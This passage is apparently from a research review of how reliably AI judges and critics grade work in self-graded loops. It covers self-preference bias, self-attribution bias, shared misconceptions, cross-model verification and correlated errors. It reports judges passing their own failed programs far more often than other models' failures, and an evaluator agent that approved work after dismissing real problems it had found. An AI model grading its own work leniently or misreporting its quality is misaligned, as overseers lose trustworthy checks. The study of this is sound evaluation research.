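The remainder is also ambiguous. A judge's own wrong answer always contains the judge's own mistake, whereas another model may have gone wrong differently. The judge could prefer its own answer because it agrees with the content. Roytburg and colleagues checked this on mathematics, programming and general knowledge by keeping only replacements that gave the *same* wrong answer. The averages for the three strongest cases were:

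| Judge | Remainder, any wrong answer | Remainder, same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 points | 11.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 points | 13.5 points |

The other eight judges had remainders at or below zero when the replacement gave the same wrong answer. Agreement on the final answer can't fully explain the results for the three judges in the table, because both candidates gave that answer, so something in the reasoning or style must have mattered. The differences between the columns also show that the choice of replacement can change an individual judge's result considerably, even though Roytburg and colleagues describe their overall findings as consistent.

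Chen and colleagues found some evidence that style affects how much judges favour their own answers. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style while keeping the content, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4.

### Self-preference in pass-or-fail grading

Most of these experiments asked a judge to choose between two answers, but a critic like Voyager's decides whether a single piece of work passes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied this kind of pass-or-fail verdict, with the judge checking an answer against one criterion at a time. It found less self-preference than when judges chose between answers.

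Their measure starts from the criteria that an answer objectively fails, and counts how many of them the judge marks as met. This is the false-acceptance rate *f* applied to single criteria. They divide the judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{f_{\text{own}}}{f_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each hidden test was a criterion, so running the program showed whether it passed. The judge had to work this out from the code. These are eight of the 12 judges, with 95% confidence intervals for the ratios.

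| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 (16.6–24.6) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 (4.9–7.2) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 (2.0–2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 (1.6–2.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 (1.6–1.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 (1.3–1.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 (1.0–1.1) |
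| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) |

Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5, the most extreme case, was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, but it marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed. Estimating that false-acceptance rate from its verdicts on unrelated models' work would have understated it by a factor of 20.

The effect was weaker elsewhere. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as using no commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1 and few were statistically significant. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has no objective results, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference. The ratios there ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5, which overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it rated other models.

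### Whether the ratios reflect difficulty

The objection that Roytburg and colleagues raised against earlier work also applies to the LiveCodeBench ratios. GPT-5's programs failed only 337 tests, and those failures are likely to be subtle, while many failures by weaker models are obvious. Even a judge with no favouritism would catch more of the obvious failures, so the ratio would exceed 1.

To test whether difficulty explained the ratios, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. If it did, the ratios should fall to about 1 among programs that are equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed at 13.7 and 14.7 in two of the harder groups and was 7.4 in an easier one. In a still easier group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio remained above 1 in most groups. The result was less clear for GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio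 was 1.1 in one hard group and 2.0 in the next, with wide intervals that included 1.

A comparison closer to the replacement test used only hidden tests that both GPT-5's program and one other model's program had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly judge that its own program had passed as to make the same mistake about Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The ratio was 7.1 for GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 for Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used between 209 and 247 tests, and all three intervals lie above 3. On HealthBench, the same comparison gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5.

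The objection about difficulty, at least in its simple form, therefore doesn't explain GPT-5's result on code. But the matched comparison covers only GPT-5, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may have misread the problem when writing its program and again when grading it, while another model's program might fail because of a plain slip that GPT-5 would catch. A ratio of 5 to 12 could then come from this repeated misreading rather than a preference for its own work. Using a replacement program with the same bug would distinguish these two explanations.

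### Familiar text and recognised text

Pombal and colleagues also tested the two explanations from 2024, using only the nine judges with publicly available weights, so the results exclude GPT-5 and Claude. They first compared a judge's own answers with others of similar perplexity.

| Test | Ratio in the quarter of answers with lowest perplexity |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) |
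| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) |

Familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference on programming tasks, where a ratio of 1.48 remains, but almost no self-preference remains on the other two tests. The judges' own answers were rarely in the higher-perplexity quarters, so the ratios there are too uncertain to use. Matching answers by quarter is also coarse, because a judge's own answers may still be the most familiar in the lowest quarter.

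The researchers then asked each judge whether it had written an answer, and split its own answers by the reply.

| Test | Own answers it recognised | Own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On programming tasks, judges were lenient with work they recognised as their own and slightly strict with other work. This fits the finding of Panickssery and colleagues, but it doesn't establish that recognition caused the leniency. A judge may be more likely to label a program as its own if the program looks correct to it, so apparent correctness could explain both the label and the lenient grade. Changing only the stated author of a program is a cleaner test of whether authorship affects the grade.

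### False acceptance without favouritism

For a self-graded loop, the replacement test divides the false-acceptance rate into two parts:

$$f_{\text{own}} = f_{\text{others on the same tasks}} + \text{self-preference}$$

Removing self-preference removes only the false acceptances it causes. Suppose the executor is right on 60% of tasks, and the critic passes 90% of right work and 40% of wrong work. Then 22.9% of the accepted work is wrong. If a tenth of the false acceptances came from favouritism, roughly the share that Roytburg and colleagues found on average, removing it would lower *f*, the pass rate for wrong work, to 36% and the share of accepted work that is wrong to 21.1%.

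Removing favouritism may leave much of the problem in place, even where the favouritism is large. If a critic passed wrong work at the rates at which Qwen2.5-72B voted for wrong answers in mathematics, removing the favouritism would lower *f* from 54.1% to 34.1%. With the same executor, the proportion of wrong work in the library would fall from 28.6% to 20.2%. These figures are only illustrations, because choosing between two answers is a different task from passing or failing one.

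The pass-or-fail verdicts on LiveCodeBench also show that low self-preference isn't enough to make a judge reliable. Gemma 3 27B had almost no self-preference but passed 52.3% of its own failures, a higher share than GPT-5, which had a self-preference ratio of 20. A low rate of false acceptance isn't enough either. Qwen 3 235B passed only 6.3% of its own failures, but its overall accuracy of 65% implies that it also rejected almost half of the correct results.

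Favouritism may matter even less in training than in a skill library. If a critic added the same bonus to every answer its model wrote, a library with a fixed pass mark would accept more wrong programs. But Multi-Agent Evolve trains only on each reward's difference from the average, so a bonus of 0.05 on every score, unlike a misconception, would cancel out.

Judges can also share errors when they have no common author to favour. Pombal and colleagues looked at 1,850 results, each for one program on a programming test that every model's program had failed. Any verdict of "pass" was therefore wrong. Judges from five model families agreed with one another more often than chance would predict, so they tended to pass the same failures. The agreement was modest (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it did not depend on a judge knowing whose work it was grading.

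## One model in separate conversations

A model has *self-attribution bias* if it rates a piece of work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier turn. This bias is easier to isolate than a judge's favouritism towards its own answer over another model's, because those two answers may differ in quality. With self-attribution bias, the work and the weights both stay the same, so a gap in knowledge can't explain why the rating changes.

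### The same patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (changes to a program's code) and rate them in three formats. In the *same-turn* format, the model writes and rates the patch in one reply. In the *previous-turn* format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, a fresh context, the patch appears in the user's message, with no earlier turns.

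The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. Khullar and colleagues picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. Each model wrote one patch per problem and rated how correct the patch was out of ten. SWE-bench's hidden tests then determined whether each patch worked.

To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad, they used AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half:

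$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{right}} > r_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{right}} = r_{\text{wrong}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Khullar and colleagues measured the figures in the first column below. The other two columns are rough estimates of what those values would mean for a skill library. The estimates assume that the ratings of right and wrong patches follow bell curves of equal width, that 90% of right patches pass, and that the executor is right 60% of the time.

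| Where the model rates its patch | AUROC | Wrong patches accepted (estimate) | Accepted patches that are wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 2% | 2% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 24% | 15% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 33% | 19% |

A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 sounds modest, but under these assumptions the library would contain about twelve times the proportion of errors.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding one point to every patch's rating would not have changed it. It fell because the ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of right ones. This may be partly because a patch already rated nine out of ten has little room to rise. With a fixed pass mark, the higher ratings would also let more wrong patches through.

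The bias mostly disappeared when the patch came from another model. AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the previous-turn format, where the conversation made the patch look like the judge's own work. So the format alone doesn't explain the leniency, and the model may recognise its own work. A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of other models' patches would miss this bias.

The paper is inconsistent about which model was the judge in its main results. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the matching graph says GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison between rating one's own code and rating another model's code also involved a change of judge. Cross-model tests with more models show the same general pattern, with the largest shifts where a model rated its own code.

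Tsui's blind spot looks similar, but there the model could stop after its mistake, whereas here it had to give a rating in every format. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risk, though not correctness, and more reasoning did not reliably help either. In several safety tests, models also tended to rate risky actions as less risky when the conversation presented them as the model's own.

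The AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context is surprisingly high for a judge that only reads the code. GPT-5 was far more lenient with its own failures on LiveCodeBench. The SWE-bench patches may have been easier to judge. AUROC also compares patches across different problems, so the model could have scored well by giving low ratings to patches for problems that looked hard, without finding the bugs. The result is therefore good evidence that the conversation can make a critic worse, but weaker evidence that a critic in a fresh context is reliable.

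### Telling the judge who wrote the work

A fresh context can still contain a statement about who wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues tested how such statements affect a judge's ratings of insecure patches. They told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each judge's average ratings under the three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

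Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such statements do matter. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the wording of every sentence was already fixed, a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the source of a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

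Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. After these adjustments, the self-preference was 0.003 points.

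That figure is an average. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the size of the bias differ between them, they again found no significant self-preference overall, but the bias varied considerably from judge to judge. A self-graded loop uses only one critic, whose bias may be well above or below the average.

The second experiment paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and labelled each one as either the judge's own or another language model's. Some labels were true and some false. A "self" label raised the rating by 0.43 points compared with an "other" label, whoever had made the selection. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with the unlabelled ratings, six judges rated "self" selections higher and "other" selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their "self" ratings, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its "other" ratings. Llama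 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered "other" more.

The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. Half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10, and Khullar and colleagues call this small because the shifts from conversational format were much larger. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label changed the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which would fall within the half-point band.

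The task probably matters as well. A judge can examine the code in a patch, but nothing in a list of story elements settles whether its originality deserves a 4 or a 5, so a label can influence that score more. The label's effect also depended on the question. For research proposals, a "self" label raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with verifiable answers. Adding their labels to SWE-bench patches in a fresh context would show whether the task explains the difference.

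Their blind result may not apply to ordinary text either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models wrote and judged medical conversations of two to eight turns. At every length, the eight judges together ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did. Individual judges again differed; Opus, for example, was harsher on its own work than the outside judges were.

Omitting the author's name is the safest choice for a self-graded loop, and it takes no extra work. But story selections have no right answers, so an unbiased rating of them can't show whether the judge would catch a mistake it shares with the executor.

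### Looking for planted mistakes

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how well a model finds planted mistakes in a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted mistakes, and then reviewed them in different conversations. In the table, *precision* is the share of reported problems that matched a planted mistake, *recall* is the share of planted mistakes that the review found, and *F1* combines the two.

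| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New conversation, with the work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

When the model reviewed the work in a new conversation, seeing only the work, it was no better at finding mistakes than in a first review in the original conversation. It reported fewer false problems, but the difference in F1 could easily be due to chance. The review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, where the model could see its first review.

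This weak result is compatible with the larger effect on SWE-bench. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest when a model judges work it has just produced. Opus planted these mistakes deliberately rather than making them while trying to get the work right, so they may not trigger the bias.

The experiment also has practical problems. The model reviewed in Korean in the old conversation and in English in the new one, and the scoring program compared its findings with descriptions in Korean. Song also excluded one of the three runs of the first review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the advantage of a new conversation over a first review would have been statistically significant.

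Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, later reused these reviews to measure how much the mistakes found in two fresh sessions overlap. Of the mistakes found in at least one session, 52.2% were found in both when the sessions used the same model, compared with 37% to 46% when they used different models. Song treats these figures as a description rather than a test of whether errors are linked, but they suggest that starting a new conversation doesn't make the same model an independent reviewer.

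### A model that agrees with itself

Separate conversations may make no difference if the executor and the critic share a misconception. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured *generator-evaluator self-consistency*, which is how often a model applies a concept the same way when producing something and when checking it.

In each test, one prompt asks the model to produce something with a certain property, and a second prompt checks whether the model treats the result as having that property. In one test, the model gives an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. In another, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers the new question. Nobody has to know the right answer, because the tests only compare the model's two responses.

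Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for chance. If *C* is the observed rate of agreement and *p* the rate expected by chance, the score is

$$\frac{C-p}{1-p}$$

On a yes-or-no question, where chance is 50%, a model that agrees with itself 80% of the time scores 0.6. Across ten models and 491 concepts, the average score was 0.89 when models judged their own valid examples and 0.40 on the "none of the above" test.

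High consistency in a critic is useful only if the first response was right. Suppose a model wrongly treats every map as needing four colours. When asked for a map that needs four, it draws one that needs only three, and when it checks the map later, it answers that four are necessary. Because the model is consistent, it accepts its own mistake. A less consistent model might have rejected the map, though it would also reject more of its correct work.

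Mancoridis and Hitzig then looked at medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. For each of 440 combinations of model and medical concept, they compared the model's consistency with how often it reproduced those mistakes, allowing for its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. They estimate that if a model reproduces 30% of the mistakes, an otherwise similar model that scores 0.2 higher on consistency would reproduce about 35%.

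This suggests, but doesn't establish, that consistent models endorse their mistakes because of shared misconceptions. The pattern holds between models, of which there were only ten. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (*p* = 0.66). That isn't too surprising, since a model can be consistent about a concept either by understanding it well or by always getting it wrong in the same way.

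A model that says yes to almost everything would also score well on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. The link weakened substantially when they removed a test in which the model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it, so leniency towards incomplete work could explain much of the result.

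### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Developers have also separated the roles in working systems. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), a post on Anthropic's engineering blog, describes three agents that build web applications. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a detailed description of the product. The generator writes the code, and the evaluator decides whether the result is good enough. The planner does only part of the proposer's job, because a person still supplies the request.

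The first version used Claude Opus 4.5. The generator built one feature at a time, first agreeing with the evaluator on what would count as finished. One agreement, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the application with Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and clicked through it as a user would. It also tested the database and the interfaces between parts of the program. If the work fell short on any criterion, the generator had to try again.

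Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent on a request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the player's input. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although a wall that the player couldn't jump over blocked the way.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the critic. The three-agent system also had a longer specification, many more rounds of work and an evaluator that used the application. It is easy to miss that a game is broken when reading its code, but obvious when playing it. A single agent with the same browser and budget would have been a useful control.

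Early runs also gave direct evidence that separating the evaluator from the generator isn't enough. The evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work, even though it had the knowledge and evidence to reject it. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran fixed many of these false acceptances by reading the evaluator's logs, finding verdicts he disagreed with and rewriting its instructions. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, but the standard of judgment still came from a person.

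A later version used Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the work only after the generator had finished building. In a music production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It could find such faults by trying the controls. But Claude can't hear, and a new conversation would not have changed that, so the evaluator was of little help in judging the music.

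The generator and the evaluator may also share errors through the criteria they agree on. If both misread the request in the same way while setting those criteria, the evaluator will test for the wrong thing, even though it never sees the rest of the generator's work. Rajasekaran had a similar worry about the planner and told it to avoid technical detail, because a mistake in the plan would carry over into everything built on it.

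### What a new conversation removes

A fresh context can remove only one of the four sources of shared error, the shared conversation. It leaves common difficulty, gaps in the model's knowledge and missing evidence in place. The critic may also still read the executor's claims about its work if the executor wrote them in the program's comments. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that removing the earlier turns can help a lot even when those turns contain no false claim, because the work no longer appears as the model's own previous reply.

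The new critic can also lack useful information. In the payroll example, if a clerk told the executor about the firm's extra closing day and nobody tells the critic, it may reject a correct program. The new conversation should therefore include the task and the facts that people supplied, but not the executor's opinion of its own work.

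## A different model as judge

A judge from a different model family may not have the critic's gaps in knowledge, which would remain if the same model judged in a new conversation. Switching is also easy, since the critic is usually just a separate request. How much this helps depends on how often the second model goes wrong in the same places, and published measurements of that seem at first to contradict each other.

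### What a verdict adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights as both executors and critics on nine sets of questions with known answers. They grouped the pairings by whether a model judged its own answers, answers from models of other sizes in its own series, or answers from other series. The critic was told that the answer was a student's, and it reasoned before giving a verdict. It always received the question and answer in a separate request, so a shared conversation can't explain any difference between the pairings.

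Their main measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In terms of the executor's accuracy *a* and the critic's acceptance rates *t* and *f* for right and wrong work, it is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)f} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{a\,t + (1-a)f}$$

With *a* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. Lowering *f* to 0.1 raises the gain to 33 points. The gain can't exceed 1 − *a*, so even a perfect critic can add at most five points when the executor is right 95% of the time.

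The formula is exact for a system that discards rejected work. Lu and colleagues also use it to predict what happens when the executor retries until the critic accepts an answer, but in that case it can overstate the gain. Suppose the executor is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5 on both halves. The formula gives a gain of 14.3 points. But with unlimited retries, every hard task eventually gets an accepted answer, usually a wrong one, and the real gain is only 5.4 points. Lu and colleagues tested retries on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per task. The predicted gains correlated well with the real ones, so the measure is good for ranking pairs even if it overstates the benefit.

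### Judging oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more from judging those of other models in the same family, and most from judging those of models in other families. They plot these results but don't tabulate them, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

Among 21 models trained beyond basic text prediction, those that solved more questions were also more accurate critics overall. But they accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

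The strongest models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. If so, most mistakes left in a finished answer are ones the model's own checking doesn't catch, and asking it to check again won't catch many more.

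Comparing models before and after this extra training supports the same account. The training raised Qwen3's average accuracy as a solver by 35.4 points and Qwen2.5's by 8.2. Both series then accepted more wrong answers and helped less when critiquing their own work, but they became better critics of other families' work.

However, these comparisons don't hold the executor constant. As with GPT-5's verdicts on programs, a strong model's own mistakes are probably subtler than those of the weaker models it judges. A strong executor also has less room for improvement. Some of the cross-family advantage would therefore appear even if a model's origin made no difference. A fairer test would compare an executor's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of an equally accurate model from another family on the same answers.

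The family labels are also loose. The DeepSeek models in the study are all Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as different families although one company makes both. If common origins cause shared errors, these labels would make the advantage of using a judge from another family look smaller than it is.

To rely less on the labels, Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' written solutions were. Using 12 of the smaller models, they converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and compared the lists. When the two models' solutions were more alike, the critic accepted wrong ones more often, both within and across families, and cross-family gains fell. They then measured similarity by the probability the critic assigned to the executor's text. The result across families was the same, but the gain within families rose very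 slightly with similarity. Similar text may reflect similar gaps in knowledge, though self-preference for familiar writing would produce much the same pattern.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In all three kinds of pairing, gains were larger on four of the nine question sets: Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle like the SAT problems on which self-correction worked well), school mathematics and competition mathematics. Gains were smaller on general knowledge, common sense, specialist science and matrix multiplication.

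Sudoku is easy to check because the critic only has to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. To check which of four statements about a chemical reaction is true, it needs to know the chemistry, which is also what the executor needed. Lu and colleagues explain the poor result on multiplication by the lack of a shortcut for checking it. (There is one, which is to multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare, but it saves little work on grids as small as theirs.)

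This limits how useful a second model can be in a self-graded loop. It helps most on puzzles and calculations, where a program could often do the check instead. On questions of fact, it helps if it has learned the fact, but its verdict doesn't show whether it has.

### Mistakes that repeat

Asking the same model several times is easier to arrange than bringing in another one, but it can't remove a mistake the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if the model gives an answer with the same meaning in all of 15 further random samples. This definition is strict, since a wrong answer the model gives 80% of the time would meet it only 3.5% of the time, and one it gives 95% of the time would meet it 46% of the time. The errors that qualify are therefore mostly ones the model makes nearly every time.

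Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights on a set of science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

A common way to detect errors is to sample several answers to a question and measure how much their meanings vary. Across four models and two sets of questions, this method had an AUROC (the probability that it rates a wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a right one) between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Self-consistent errors by definition don't vary in meaning, while some right answers do, so the method can rate the right answers as more likely to be wrong.

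Voting among a critic's verdicts fails for the same reason. If *p* is the probability that one verdict is right, the probability that a majority of *k* verdicts is right, for odd *k*, is

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

The accuracy of a majority vote rises with the number of votes, *k*, when the chance that a single verdict is right, *p*, is above one half, and falls when *p* is below one half. For example, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on each criterion as a critic of coding agents. On the 19.8% of criteria where most of its verdicts were wrong, single verdicts were right 10.5% of the time, votes of three 6.5% and votes of seven 2.4%. With nine votes, its overall score fell by 3.6 points, while those of five other critics rose by between 0.6 and 4.0 points.

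### Reading a second model's internal signals

Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely made the same self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama wasn't necessarily right on the other 90.4%, since it may have been wrong in a different way or only some of the time.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. A *probe* is a small program trained to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong. They trained one probe on the executor's activations and another on those of a second model reading the same answer, then combined the two scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 over the executor's probe alone. When they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, the gain was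 0.05 to 0.10.

They also varied the second model's size and series for one executor, Qwen2.5-7B. The executor's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors in the science questions.

| Size of second model | Same series (Qwen2.5) | Different series (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| 70 or 72 billion weights | 0.869 | 0.879 |

Changing the series added about 0.01, and using the larger model added about 0.03. The exact figures don't mean much with only one executor and one set of questions, but they suggest that an improvement credited to a judge's origin may come from its ability. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination did not use the executor's own activations.

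A self-graded loop couldn't build these probes by itself, because they are trained on answers labeled right or wrong, and those labels have to come from an outside check.

### When the second model finds an answer unlikely

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tried a method that needs no labels. A second model reads the executor's answer, and they calculate the answer's perplexity for that model. High perplexity means the second model would have been unlikely to write those words, which may be a sign of a mistake. The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to write anything.

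On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73. The executor's own uncertainty scored only 0.59, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer. In one extreme pairing, OLMo-7B's uncertainty was no better than guessing (0.50), while Qwen-7B's perplexity on OLMo-7B's answers scored 0.90.

Gorbett and Jana also compared three ways of using the second model. The figures are AUROCs averaged over pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five points higher than the executor's.

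| How they used the second model | MMLU | Trivia, with a source passage | Trivia, from memory | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the answer was true | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Measured the answer's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Had it answer too, and compared | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking the second model directly to judge the answer, which is roughly what most self-graded loops do, was close to useless. The second model had to reply at once, without the reasoning that Lu and colleagues allowed their critics, so the result probably doesn't apply to a critic that works through the problem first. Having it answer the question independently worked best, especially in mathematics. But if the second model is right more often than the executor, one might as well keep its answer, and the main reason to use it only as a critic is cost.

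The method failed badly when Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to look *less* suspicious than right ones, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models' accuracy differed by only one point. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge or nearly identical accuracy, but they didn't check whether the models missed the same questions. Wording is another possible cause, since perplexity also rises when a right answer uses a phrase the second model was unlikely to produce.

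On trivia, the signal was generally better when the second model was much more accurate than the executor (0.78 for large differences in accuracy, 0.59 for small ones). On MMLU, the difference in accuracy hardly mattered, and models of the same size from different families did as well as much stronger ones. The second model seems to need less knowledge to choose among four given answers than to judge an answer written from memory. Gorbett and Jana tested no second model less accurate than the executor, so their results don't show whether a weaker one from another family would help.

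### Do different models make different mistakes?

The largest study of this question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models shared wrong answers more often when they had the same developer or underlying design. Accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different developers.

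That last result is bad news for anyone hoping to pair two of the best models, but shared gaps in knowledge aren't the only possible reason for it. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which is the common difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case two models that both know the right answer will appear to make the same error. Such cases make up a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve.

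Raw agreement is also misleading because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel and colleagues designed their similarity metric, CAPA, to correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. The name stands for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". For questions with *n* options,

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

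Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models would agree if each picked an answer according to its own probabilities, and *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer. *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. CAPA is 0 when the models agree no more than *c*<sub>exp</sub> and 1 when they always agree.

Goel and colleagues found that a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own, and that the effect is larger for small judges. A judge can therefore show something like self-preference toward a different model. They also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

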